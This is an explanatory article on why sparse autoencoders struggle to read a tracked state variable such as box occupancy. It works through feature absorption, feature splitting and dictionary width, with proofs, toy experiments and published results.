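# Feature absorption and feature splitting: why a tracked variable is hard to read from a sparse dictionary

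## What is a state variable, and how is it meant to be read from a sparse dictionary?

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Much of that text describes a world that changes, and a model that predicts it well needs some record of the world's current state. For example, a short story might read, "The apple is in the box. Maria washes a cup. Maria takes the apple out of the box." Whether the box has something in it is a *state variable*, a quantity that the model must keep and revise as it reads. Its value is "occupied" after the first sentence, stays "occupied" through the second, and becomes "empty" after the third.

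Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, want to know where a model keeps this value and which of its parts change it. One of their main tools is a sparse dictionary, a second, much simpler network that breaks each of the model's internal vectors into a small number of more or less readable pieces. Two side effects of sparse training make the value harder to read. In feature absorption, a general unit of the dictionary stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific unit activates in its place. In feature splitting, one unit of a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower units in a larger one.

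### Holding a state and updating it

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, turned stories like Maria's into a test. The model gets an English description of some boxes and their contents, then a series of operations, and has to give the final contents. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, draw the most important distinction for reading such a model, between an action and a state. If u_t is the action at step t, the state is the result of all the actions so far, in order: s_t = u_0 u_1 … u_t. "Takes the apple out" is an action stated in the text, while "the box is empty" is a state the model has to infer. The two are easy to confuse in practice. A unit that activates on the words "takes out" and stops three words later follows the action, whereas a record of the state should still be present much later in the text.

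Inside the transformer, every token position has its own vector, the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two kinds of *component*. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the present one, and an MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) then works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

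x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the outputs of all attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

A component can only add to the residual stream, so what it adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and reports hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons cancel earlier output by writing its negative.

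On this picture, the model holds the box's state when attention heads carry "occupied" to later positions, where it stays in the residual stream from layer to layer. The model updates the state when some component adds a vector that turns "occupied" into "empty" around the words that report the removal. An analyst wants to identify which head or MLP layer adds that vector.

Real models may not work this way, though. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that quite small models can track entities, and that large enough ones do so more accurately than humans. But a model can answer a question about the box without having kept a running record of it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in CodeLlama-13B, using stories with seven boxes.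 They trained simple classifiers on the residual stream at the last token before the answer. Classifiers for which box each object was in got less than 30% right on objects the story had mentioned, where guessing gives about 12%. Classifiers for whether an object was in the box the question asked about got close to 90%, where guessing gives 50%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it is clear which box matters.

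When an object is removed, the model attaches a "removed" tag to it, and this tag depends little on which box the object left. So when a story described removing a hat from a box that had never held it, CodeLlama-13B dropped the hat from its real box in 84% of examples, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

Li and colleagues found a different pattern in models they trained to follow a series of reshufflings. In one of the two mechanisms that emerged, the model combines neighbouring actions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on up the layers. A middle layer then holds the net effect of a stretch of actions, and the state itself appears only near the end of the computation.

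So an analyst could search the middle of Maria's story for an "occupied" signal that no dictionary could find, because the model never computed it there. The box is still a fair example of what people hope to read, as long as they first check that the variable exists at the token and layer they are reading.

### What a sparse dictionary computes

Suppose that it does exist. It will probably not have a coordinate of the residual stream to itself. Models represent more properties than they have dimensions, by letting the directions for different properties overlap, and Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, show many single neurons that respond to a crowd of unrelated phrases as a result. A sparse dictionary tries to undo the overlap. The most common kind is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It takes an activation a, such as the residual stream vector at one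 token and one layer, and computes two things, here in the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

a_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder equation produces f, a long list of numbers with one entry for each *latent*, or unit of the dictionary. To compute an entry, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation a with that latent's row of W_enc, adds the latent's bias, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces any negative result with zero. A latent "fires" when its entry is above zero. The decoder equation then multiplies each latent's column of W_dec by its entry in f and adds the scaled columns and a fixed offset to get a_hat, the reconstruction of the activation. Each latent therefore has two directions, which the equations don't force to agree: an encoder direction that determines when it fires, and a decoder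 direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it does.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, in the standard form given by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*:

loss = ||a − a_hat||² + λ ||f||₁

The squared difference penalizes poor reconstruction. The other term is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ, which discourages many latents from firing at once. The decoder columns keep a fixed length during training, because otherwise the penalty could be reduced by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. Training uses no labels for concepts such as a box, and the hope is that a sparse description will also be readable.

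People usually compare dictionaries by L0 and width. *L0* is the average number of latents that fire on one activation, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. *Width* is the number of latents in the dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) decomposed 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 units, according to Anthropic's summary. Widths have grown since then. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses dictionaries with 163,840 latents.

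Sparsity is only a proxy for readability, and a very sparse dictionary can still be unreadable. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of a dictionary with unlimited width and an L0 of 1. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but an analyst would learn nothing from it. In practice, reconstruction is also imperfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a small model, and the SAEs left 1–15% of the variance in its activations unexplained. Part of a state variable could lie in that unexplained variance, where no latent would show it.

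Transcoders and crosscoders are closely related to SAEs. A *transcoder* learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, instead of reconstructing its own input. A *crosscoder* shares one set of latents among several layers, so a property that persists through the model need not appear as a new latent at every layer (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*). That would suit a state variable well, but *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper on crosscoder design, reports that only one or two layers effectively drive each latent in standard crosscoders.

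Many of these papers call the latents "features". But people also use "feature" for a property that the model itself represents, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition. It is safer to call a unit of the dictionary a latent and keep "feature" for something in the model. Whether a particular latent matches a particular feature then has to be settled by evidence.

### How an analyst finds a latent and tests it

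Among 65,000 latents there may be one for "the box is occupied", but the analyst needs labels to find it. The usual standard of comparison is a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations from many stories, each labeled "occupied" or "empty". A *k-sparse probe* is a linear probe that uses only the k most useful units. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it for neurons, and others now apply it to latents. With k = 1, it selects a single latent, which is the natural candidate for the *main latent*, the one the analyst treats as representing the variable. Chanin and colleagues mostly chose the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the direction of an ordinary linear probe, and the two methods gave similar results.

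The chosen latent is scored on precision, the share of its firings that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. Gurnee and colleagues also use these scores to diagnose what has gone wrong. High precision with low recall suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the labeled property, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall suggests that it represents something broader or mixes unrelated properties.

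If the word "apple" occurs in every story with an occupied box and in none with an empty one, a probe can score perfectly just by detecting that word. The stories therefore have to include empty boxes that used to hold an apple.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Tang and colleagues found this with the "removed" tag. Their classifiers could detect the tag at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box number. Yet erasing it at the box number didn't change the model's answers about the removed object, while erasing it at the object's name made the object reappear in the answers.

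*Ablation* means erasing part of a model's computation to see what changes. To ablate a latent, the analyst sets its activation to zero, runs the rest of the model, and measures the effect on some output, such as how much higher the model scores "apple" than "nothing" as the next word after "The box contains". Doing this for every latent is slow, so researchers often use *attribution*, which estimates each latent's or component's contribution, commonly from gradients, without a separate run for each one.

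### Four requirements for a reliable reading

With a main latent in hand, the analyst of Maria's story is hoping for four things:

1. Recall: the latent fires at every token where the box is occupied.
2. Precision: it is silent wherever the box is empty.
3. Timing: its activation changes only when the occupancy changes, and not because Maria has started washing a cup.
4. Traceability: its inputs reveal which component made the change.

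For an SAE on the residual stream, traceability starts with simple arithmetic. The activation a is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, so the dot product of a with the latent's encoder direction splits into one contribution from each. In an example with invented numbers, the latent's bias is −1. After the first sentence, the embedding contributes 0.2, an attention head 2.5 and an MLP layer 0.3. With the bias, the total is 2.0, so the latent fires. After the removal, the embedding and the head contribute the same as before, but the MLP layer contributes −2.4. The total is now −0.7, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the MLP layer appears responsible for the update. The split is exact but shows only the last step. If an attention head had copied "empty" from an earlier position, the split would attribute the update to that head, even though another component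 had computed "empty" at the earlier position.

Absorption can lower recall and distort the apparent timing of changes. Suppose the dictionary has one latent for "the box is occupied" and another for "the box holds an apple". A box that holds an apple is always occupied, and training rewards a code with fewer active latents, so the apple latent can come to supply the "occupied" direction as well while the general latent stays off. An analyst who watches only the general latent will conclude that the box is empty. If Maria then swaps the apple for a pear, the general latent switches on, and the analyst will think an empty box has just been filled, although it was occupied before and after the swap.

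The whole list assumes that there is one latent to read, and splitting undermines that assumption. If a small dictionary has a single "occupied" latent, a larger one might instead have separate latents for food, tools and clothes in the box, none of which tracks occupancy on its own.

Both effects reduce traceability because the arithmetic above explains the activation of only one chosen latent. If the apple latent activates in place of the general latent, the arithmetic for the general latent shows what kept it inactive, and the component that registered the apple's arrival may not stand out. If food, tools and clothes have separate latents, each latent has its own list of responsible components, and the analyst has to decide how to combine the lists.

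## Why does sparse training make a general latent stop firing?

The general "occupied" latent can stop firing when the apple latent fires, because training penalizes two active latents more than one. Chanin and colleagues, who coined the term "feature absorption", support this argument with a short proof and toy experiments in which they knew the true features.

### The proof

Suppose f1 is a parent feature ("the box is occupied") and f2 is a child feature ("the box holds an apple"). The proof treats them as perpendicular unit vectors. If we ignore unrelated features, the activation at a token is f1 + f2 with probability p11, f1 alone with probability p10, and zero otherwise, so the child never appears without the parent.

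The dictionary has one latent for each feature and no biases. Chanin and colleagues give the two latents weights that depend on a single number d between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the parent's direction has moved into the child's latent:

main latent: encoder row f1 − d f2, decoder column f1

child's latent: encoder row f2, decoder column f2 + d f1

At d = 0, each latent matches its own feature, and at d = 1, absorption is complete. For values in between, the main latent's encoder has a negative component along the child feature, so the main latent activates less when the apple is present. The child latent's decoder column supplies the missing part of the reconstruction.

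Write z1 and z2 for the activations of the two latents. Since the features are at right angles, f1·f2 = 0, and the cases work out as follows:

- If the input is f1, then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, and the reconstruction is f1.
- If the input is f1 + f2, then z1 = 1 − d and z2 = 1. The reconstruction is (1 − d) f1 + (f2 + d f1), which is f1 + f2.
- If the input is zero, both latents are silent and so is the reconstruction.

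The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of d, so that part of the loss gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sparsity part does. The activations add up to 1 when the parent appears alone and to 2 − d when the child is there too, which makes the expected cost

p11 (2 − d) + p10.

This falls steadily as d rises, as long as the child appears at all.

In the main toy experiment, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so p11 is 0.05 and p10 is 0.20. The sparsity penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. Full absorption lowers the main latent's recall from 100% to 80%, because the latent fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent. If an analyst counts every nonzero activation, recall stays at 100% until d reaches 1, because for any smaller d the main latent still fires at strength 1 − d when the child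 is present.

Chanin and colleagues multiplied the sparsity penalty by 0.00003 in this experiment, so full absorption lowers the loss by less than 0.000002. That reduction can still be enough to favor absorption, because absorption adds no reconstruction error to offset it.

The same arithmetic applies to several children. Suppose three objects each have their own latent, each is in the box on 5% of inputs, and no two are ever there together. If all three latents absorb "occupied", the main latent fires only when the box holds something that has no latent of its own. That is 10 of every 25 occupied boxes, so its recall is 40%.

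In the proof, the child's decoder column grows longer as d rises, reaching √2 at d = 1, whereas SAE training usually holds the columns at a fixed length. With columns of length one, the child's latent must fire at about 1.41 instead of 1 to rebuild a box with an apple in it. Full absorption then has a sparsity penalty of about 0.27 instead of 0.25, which is still lower than the 0.30 without absorption. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the calculation in general for latents of length one and also finds that absorption has a lower penalty than keeping the features apart.

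### What trained toy dictionaries do

Training does not always find a solution that has lower loss in theory, so Chanin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on synthetic data. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always with strength 1.0. Every input was the sum of the features present. The dictionary had four latents, one for each feature, so a shortage of latents can't explain the results.

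When the four features appeared independently, the dictionary recovered all of them exactly. The common feature and a given rare one occurred together by chance on about 1.25% of inputs, but the rare feature appeared without the common one three times as often. In those cases, a latent that merged the two would have added the common feature's direction, and the common feature's own latent could not have subtracted it because activations can't be negative.

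Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare features appear only when the common feature did, still on 5% of inputs overall, and changed nothing else. The trained dictionary took the form that the proof describes at d = 1. The main latent's decoder column still pointed exactly along the parent, but its encoder now responded to "parent without child". The child's latent detected the child and added both parent and child to the reconstruction. The dictionary recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before.

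The main latent's decoder column matches "occupied" perfectly, and the problem is entirely in the encoder, so inspecting decoder directions to decide what a latent means will not reveal it.

Features in a real model probably vary in strength, so the next experiment let the parent's strength vary around 1.0. In another, the strengths stayed fixed but the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. Chanin and colleagues give sample activations for both:

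| Experiment | Parent present at | Child present at | Main latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Child is alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

When the parent feature can vary in strength, the main latent's activation drops from 1.00 to 0.22 if the child feature is also active, even though the parent's strength hasn't changed. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. Their explanation is that the child's latent supplies the parent's direction in a fixed proportion, so it can't follow changes in the parent's strength, and the main latent fires weakly to correct for this.

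The numbers in the table match this explanation. If the decoder columns have length one, a child's latent that fires at 1.27 and supplies 1.00 of the child's direction also supplies about 0.78 of the parent's, because 1.27² is roughly 1.00² + 0.78². The main latent supplies another 0.22, which brings the parent's total to the required 1.00. In the next row, the total is 0.78 + 0.12 = 0.90. When the parent's strength is only 0.75, the child's latent alone supplies slightly too much, so the main latent does not fire.

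So when the child is present, the main latent's activation is the parent's strength minus about 0.78, or zero if the parent is weaker than that. This makes it a bad gauge of a state variable. A 10% fall in the parent's strength, from 1.00 to 0.90, cuts the latent's activation by almost half, and a 25% fall makes the parent look absent. An analyst who ignores weak activations, as people often do to filter out noise, would miss the parent in all three rows.

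Absorption is weaker in the experiment where the child occasionally appears without its parent. The main latent keeps two thirds of its strength when the child is present. By the same arithmetic, the child's latent carries about 0.3 of the parent's direction, and it adds that amount even when the parent is absent. In the box example, if "apple" sometimes comes up when the box is empty, the apple latent adds a weak "occupied" signal to the reconstruction of the empty box. These errors, which don't occur in strict hierarchies, limit absorption but don't prevent it. This matters because few pairs of concepts in real text follow a hierarchy without exception.

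Absorption also occurs in dictionaries trained without an L1 penalty, the term that adds up the activations. For a batch of B inputs, a BatchTopK dictionary keeps the k × B largest activations, sets the others to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. Chanin and colleagues trained one with k = 2 on twelve features at right angles to each other. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while each of the other ten features appeared independently on 15%. The dictionary showed the same clear pattern of absorption.

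A general latent stops firing because sparse training limits the number of activations, and absorbing the parent feature frees some of them to reduce error elsewhere. In this experiment, each input contains 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the two activations the dictionary allows. With full absorption, the dictionary needs only 1.90. The limit of two is also a weakness of the experiment, since it was too low from the start to give every feature its own latent every time. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a BatchTopK dictionary would do with activations to spare.

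### A cost counted one input at a time

Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that L1 and TopK penalties both measure sparsity separately for each input. Suppose one story has an apple in the box and another has a rare object with no latent of its own. The code with the lowest loss gets the "occupied" direction from the apple latent in the first story and from the general latent in the second. No term in the loss compares the two codes, so training does not favor representing occupancy with the same latent in both. They call this a lack of cross-sample consistency and consider it the root cause of both absorption and splitting.

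They argue that, under TopK, an input with both the parent and child features uses two active latents if each feature has its own, but only one if the child's latent represents both. The other active latent can then be used for a different feature.

One test of the diagnosis is to replace the per-input penalty with one that spans many inputs and see whether the preference changes. Jin and colleagues base their remedy on such a penalty. It takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over a whole batch, then adds the results across latents. In 100 inputs at the toy rates, 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both parent and child. The penalty is √25 + √5, or about 7.24, with separate latents and √20 + √10, or about 7.63, with full absorption. Full absorption now has the larger penalty, as the diagnosis predicts.

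However, the penalty on this path is about 7.07 at d = 1/3, which is lower than at either zero or full absorption. Similarly, the guarantee that Jin and colleagues derive holds only above a certain degree of absorption. A penalty computed separately for each input therefore accounts for the pull towards *full* absorption, but one computed across inputs can still favour some sharing of directions.

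"Root cause" also seems too strong because a dictionary trained with the same per-input penalty recovered Chanin and colleagues' independent features perfectly. Absorption required both a penalty of this kind and a parent-child relation in the data. In the toy experiments, removing the relation was enough to eliminate absorption.

### Does training have to end there?

The proof compares members of one family of weights, all chosen in advance, and finds that the loss falls along the path from d = 0 to d = 1. This doesn't show that sparse training makes a general latent stop firing, because some quite different dictionary might have an even lower loss, or training might never come near this path. Chanin and colleagues say their conclusion holds if the SAE learns weights of this form or is constrained to them.

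Some theorems guarantee recovery of the true features, but their assumptions exclude feature hierarchies. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves recovery for features that rarely occur together. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can fully recover the true features when they are so sparse that nearly every input contains only one. In a hierarchy, a child feature always occurs with its parent, so neither assumption holds.

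*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) instead works out what must be true of any dictionary that training can't improve by a small change, without assuming anything about how the data were generated. The loss is the usual one, with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one, but the latents take the best nonnegative activations for each input, unconstrained by an encoder.

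For two latents A and B, his condition concerns the inputs on which A is off. To check it, we subtract B's overall average from its activations on those inputs, then divide by the absolute value of the lowest value B ever reaches after the same subtraction. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder columns must lie between the smallest and largest results. If B varies freely while A is off, this range is wide and almost any angle satisfies the condition. But if B fires only when A fires, B is always at its minimum while A is off, so every result is −1. The cosine must then be 1, which means the two columns point the same way and the latents are duplicates.

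So an optimal dictionary can't contain two distinct latents if one fires only when the other does. This is much more general than the statement in the proof. Within the proof's family of weights, it rules out every d below 1, because the child's latent then fires only when the main latent does. It allows d = 1, where the two never fire together. It also allows partial absorption, where the two sometimes fire together but the child's latent fires alone when the parent is weak.

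Dorrell also makes a geometric point that fills part of the gap in the proof. If two latents with different directions fire on one input, a single latent aligned with that input could rebuild it equally well with less total activation, provided the dictionary has room for it. In the two-feature case, the fully absorbed dictionary has such a latent for each kind of input, one along f1 and one along f1 + f2. So no dictionary with unit-length columns can rebuild these inputs perfectly with a lower L1 penalty, even one outside the proof's family.

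On this account, absorption and splitting are closely related because both replace a parent and its children with mutually exclusive latents. Dorrell describes absorption as a split in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others".

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. This is weaker support than it seems, since a pair can pass just because the narrower latent fires without the broader one on a few tokens. But when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on code, he did find violations, which tended to involve one latent that fired only within the range of another. An SAE that passes on its training data may therefore show a different structure on the unusual text that researchers write for their experiments. Dorrell acknowledges that his conditions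 are necessary but not sufficient, and that his theory leaves out the encoder, where absorption creates the gap in the general latent's firing.

Even careful training may stay in such a state once it gets there. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies give rise to absorption patterns that are partial minima of the loss, roughly, points where adjusting one set of weights while the other stays fixed does not reduce the loss. Its example is a dictionary with one unit for Border Collies and another for the remaining three breeds of dog.

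*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean nearly the reverse, where the children disappear into a shared parent direction, as when apple, banana and pear all become "fruit". In its model, each child is the parent's direction plus a part of its own of size α, and every active latent adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss. If k children are present, giving each its own latent adds λk, while using a single parent latent adds λ plus an error of α²k. The single parent latent gives the lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

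With only one child present, that point never comes. The loss is λ with the single child latent and λ + α² with the parent latent, so the child latent gives the lower loss at any λ. Each child latent in this model already contains the parent's direction, so it is an absorbing latent in Chanin and colleagues' sense. A box with one object corresponds to k = 1. If the box holds several objects from the same family, a high enough λ could make the parent latent give the lower loss, and the dictionary would keep "fruit" but lose "apple". Zhang and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on synthetic data of this kind, and the switch came within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings.

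All of this theory describes the best dictionaries, or at least ones that small changes can't improve. Experiments are needed to show whether training reaches them. The results of the largest test so far are discouraging about the dictionaries in general but provide little evidence about absorption. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) packed 256 synthetic features into 64 dimensions, with up to eight present at a time on average, and trained 200 SAEs on them with a standard L1 penalty. In most settings, some or all of the features formed parent-child pairs. None of the SAEs recovered the full set of features, and none contained a latent that met the paper's criterion for a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to one.

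Instead, the dictionaries rebuilt their inputs almost perfectly with latents that did not match the true features. For a typical feature, the closest latent had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, below the 0.95 that Plascencia required for a match. The codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones. Doubling the training made almost no difference in the setting where he tried it, and another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common method also recovered no features and merged none.

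Plascencia concludes that trained SAEs need not reach the minima that the theory describes, and his results support that for this setting. They are little evidence either way about absorption, because the dictionaries failed just as badly without parent-child pairs, and a dictionary that has not learned the parent can't show whether a child would absorb it. His setting is also far more crowded than the toy experiments, and he used the plainest type of SAE, without the adjustments people make in practice. Absorption appears as the proof predicts with four features at right angles, but no recognizable latents form with 256 crowded ones. SAEs for language models seem to fall between these two cases, because they do produce latents that people can name. For these SAEs, the theory gives a strong reason to expect absorption but no estimate of how often it happens.

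## How does the size of a dictionary change what its latents stand for?

The toy dictionaries in the last section had exactly one latent for each true feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers have to guess how wide to make its dictionary, and the width they choose changes which latents appear.

Bricken and colleagues described this effect in 2023 and named it *feature splitting*. They trained dictionaries of several widths on the same one-layer transformer and compared the latents that fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A single latent covered base64 text in the dictionary with 512 latents, compared with three in the one with 4,096 and many more in the one with 16,384.

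Of the three latents, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. The third had no obvious meaning until the researchers decoded the strings where it fired most strongly and found readable text. The split between letters and digits also matches a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the digit latent raises the scores of digits much less than the letter latent does.

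Most of the later evidence suggests that the effect of dictionary size is more complicated than Bricken and colleagues conjectured. They proposed that there is an ideal set of "true features", often in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of it. If so, widening a dictionary would be like increasing the resolution of a photograph, and an analyst of Maria's story could use a narrow dictionary to read "the box is occupied" and a wide one to read "the box holds an apple".

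### Why extra latents go to frequent sub-cases

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat dictionary training as a problem of allocating latents. In their simplest case, a feature with no latent adds 1 to the loss whenever it occurs, because the reconstruction misses it. A feature with its own latent adds only the sparsity penalty λ. Giving a latent to a missing feature therefore lowers the loss by 1 − λ per occurrence.

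The same calculation shows when a new latent is better used for a sub-case than for a missing feature. Suppose the dictionary already has latents for "occupied" and "food". A box of food activates both, which adds 2λ to the loss. A new latent for "occupied by food" would add only λ. If λ is 0.1, the new latent reduces the loss by 0.1 each time the sub-case occurs, while a latent for the missing feature reduces it by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The sub-case is therefore the better use if it is more than nine times as common. Frequencies in text easily differ by that much, since a few things come up constantly and most come up almost never. A wider dictionary will therefore tend to gain some latents for rare features and some for frequent sub-cases of features it already had.

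The sub-cases can also be combinations of independent features, which form no hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one active, so the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" once the dictionary is large enough. Chanin and colleagues' toy dictionary kept independent features in separate latents, but it had no spare latents for combinations.

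A state variable could therefore have no latent of its own. Suppose a token concerns one of ten objects and one of seven boxes. A dictionary could represent this with 17 latents, one for each object and each box, with two active at once. It could also use 70 latents, one for each pair of object and box, with only one active. None of the 70 would stand for the apple regardless of which box it is in, or for box 3 regardless of what it holds.

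### A test for splitting

Chanin and colleagues devised a test for splitting that uses an easily labeled property, the first letter of a token. They train a k-sparse probe on the best latents for a letter, add one more latent, and compare the F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the added latent as part of a split. They chose 0.03 after looking at clear cases, where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

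One clear case of splitting is the letter L in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents at layer 0. Gemma Scope is an open collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. F1 for L rises sharply when a second latent is added to the probe. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an upper-case L. A second latent makes little difference for the letter N. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested, splits were more common where L0 was lower.

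The test misses small sub-cases. Suppose the latents found so far have no false positives but miss a share m of the true cases. A further latent that catches all the missed cases raises F1 by m/(2 − m), which is above 0.03 only if m is more than about 6%. The test also doesn't distinguish splitting from absorption when the absorbed case is common. In the toy hierarchy with full absorption, the main latent has 80% recall and an F1 of 0.89. Adding the child's latent raises F1 to 1.00, so the test would count this absorption as a split.

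Chanin and colleagues point out that a split like that of L is not necessarily a problem. Both latents are easy to recognize and together they cover the letter, so an analyst can check whether either one fires. The same check would work for Maria's box if the dictionary had recognizable latents for food, tools and clothes and the box never held anything else. When Maria swaps the apple for a hammer, the food latent switches off and the tool latent switches on, so one of the three is still firing. But if a fourth latent covers books and the analyst doesn't know about it, a box of books will look empty.

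*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes a dictionary with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general, although the general category may be what matters for the model's behaviour. An analyst can still detect punctuation by watching all three latents, but no longer has a single one to ablate.

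The opposite way of combining latents, requiring several to fire together, has a geometric limit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a finite group of ReLU latents can pick out a set of activations exactly only if no other activations lie inside the set's convex hull or come arbitrarily close to a point in it. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains the set. Suppose a model recorded the number of objects in the box as a position along a straight line. The activations for two objects would lie between those for one and three, so no group of latents could fire together for "one or three" but not for two, however wide the dictionary. An analyst would need one group for "one", another for "three", and a rule that accepts either.

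### A wider dictionary is not just a finer one

Leask and colleagues tested whether every latent in a wide dictionary is part of some latent in a narrow one, as it would be if widening a dictionary only divided the same information more finely. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Using a method they call *SAE stitching*, they added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

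There are far too many combinations to test, so cosine similarity serves as a shortcut for sorting latents. A latent counts as novel if its decoder column has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder column in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 are novel compared with the smallest. Adding novel latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3, so an analyst using that dictionary would not have had even a coarse version of this latent to look at.

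The other 879 latents do resemble latents in the smaller dictionary, but some resemble several at once. Splitting alone would not produce such latents, but merging would, as when "blue" and "square" combine into "blue square". Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that latents at one width can both split and merge to form those at the next, so the latents do not form a tree across widths.

Leask and colleagues' figures also show how much narrower the latents get. The last column here divides L0 by width, which gives the share of tokens on which an average latent fires:

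| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 2.6% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.045% |

The widest dictionary has 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about nine more of them fire at a time. The average latent fires on one token in 22 in the narrowest dictionary and on one in about 2,200 in the widest. A state such as "the box is occupied" can hold for long stretches of a story. Because these rates are averages, a wide dictionary could still contain a latent that fires throughout such a stretch, but it would fire far more often than most of the others.

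The narrow latents of a wide dictionary also seem to be divisible. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. They used the 49,152 columns of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 latents, with an average of four active for each column. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

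To test whether such breakdowns made sense in general, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the researchers replaced the parts with their closest matches from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. Many of the latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of latents in a narrower one.

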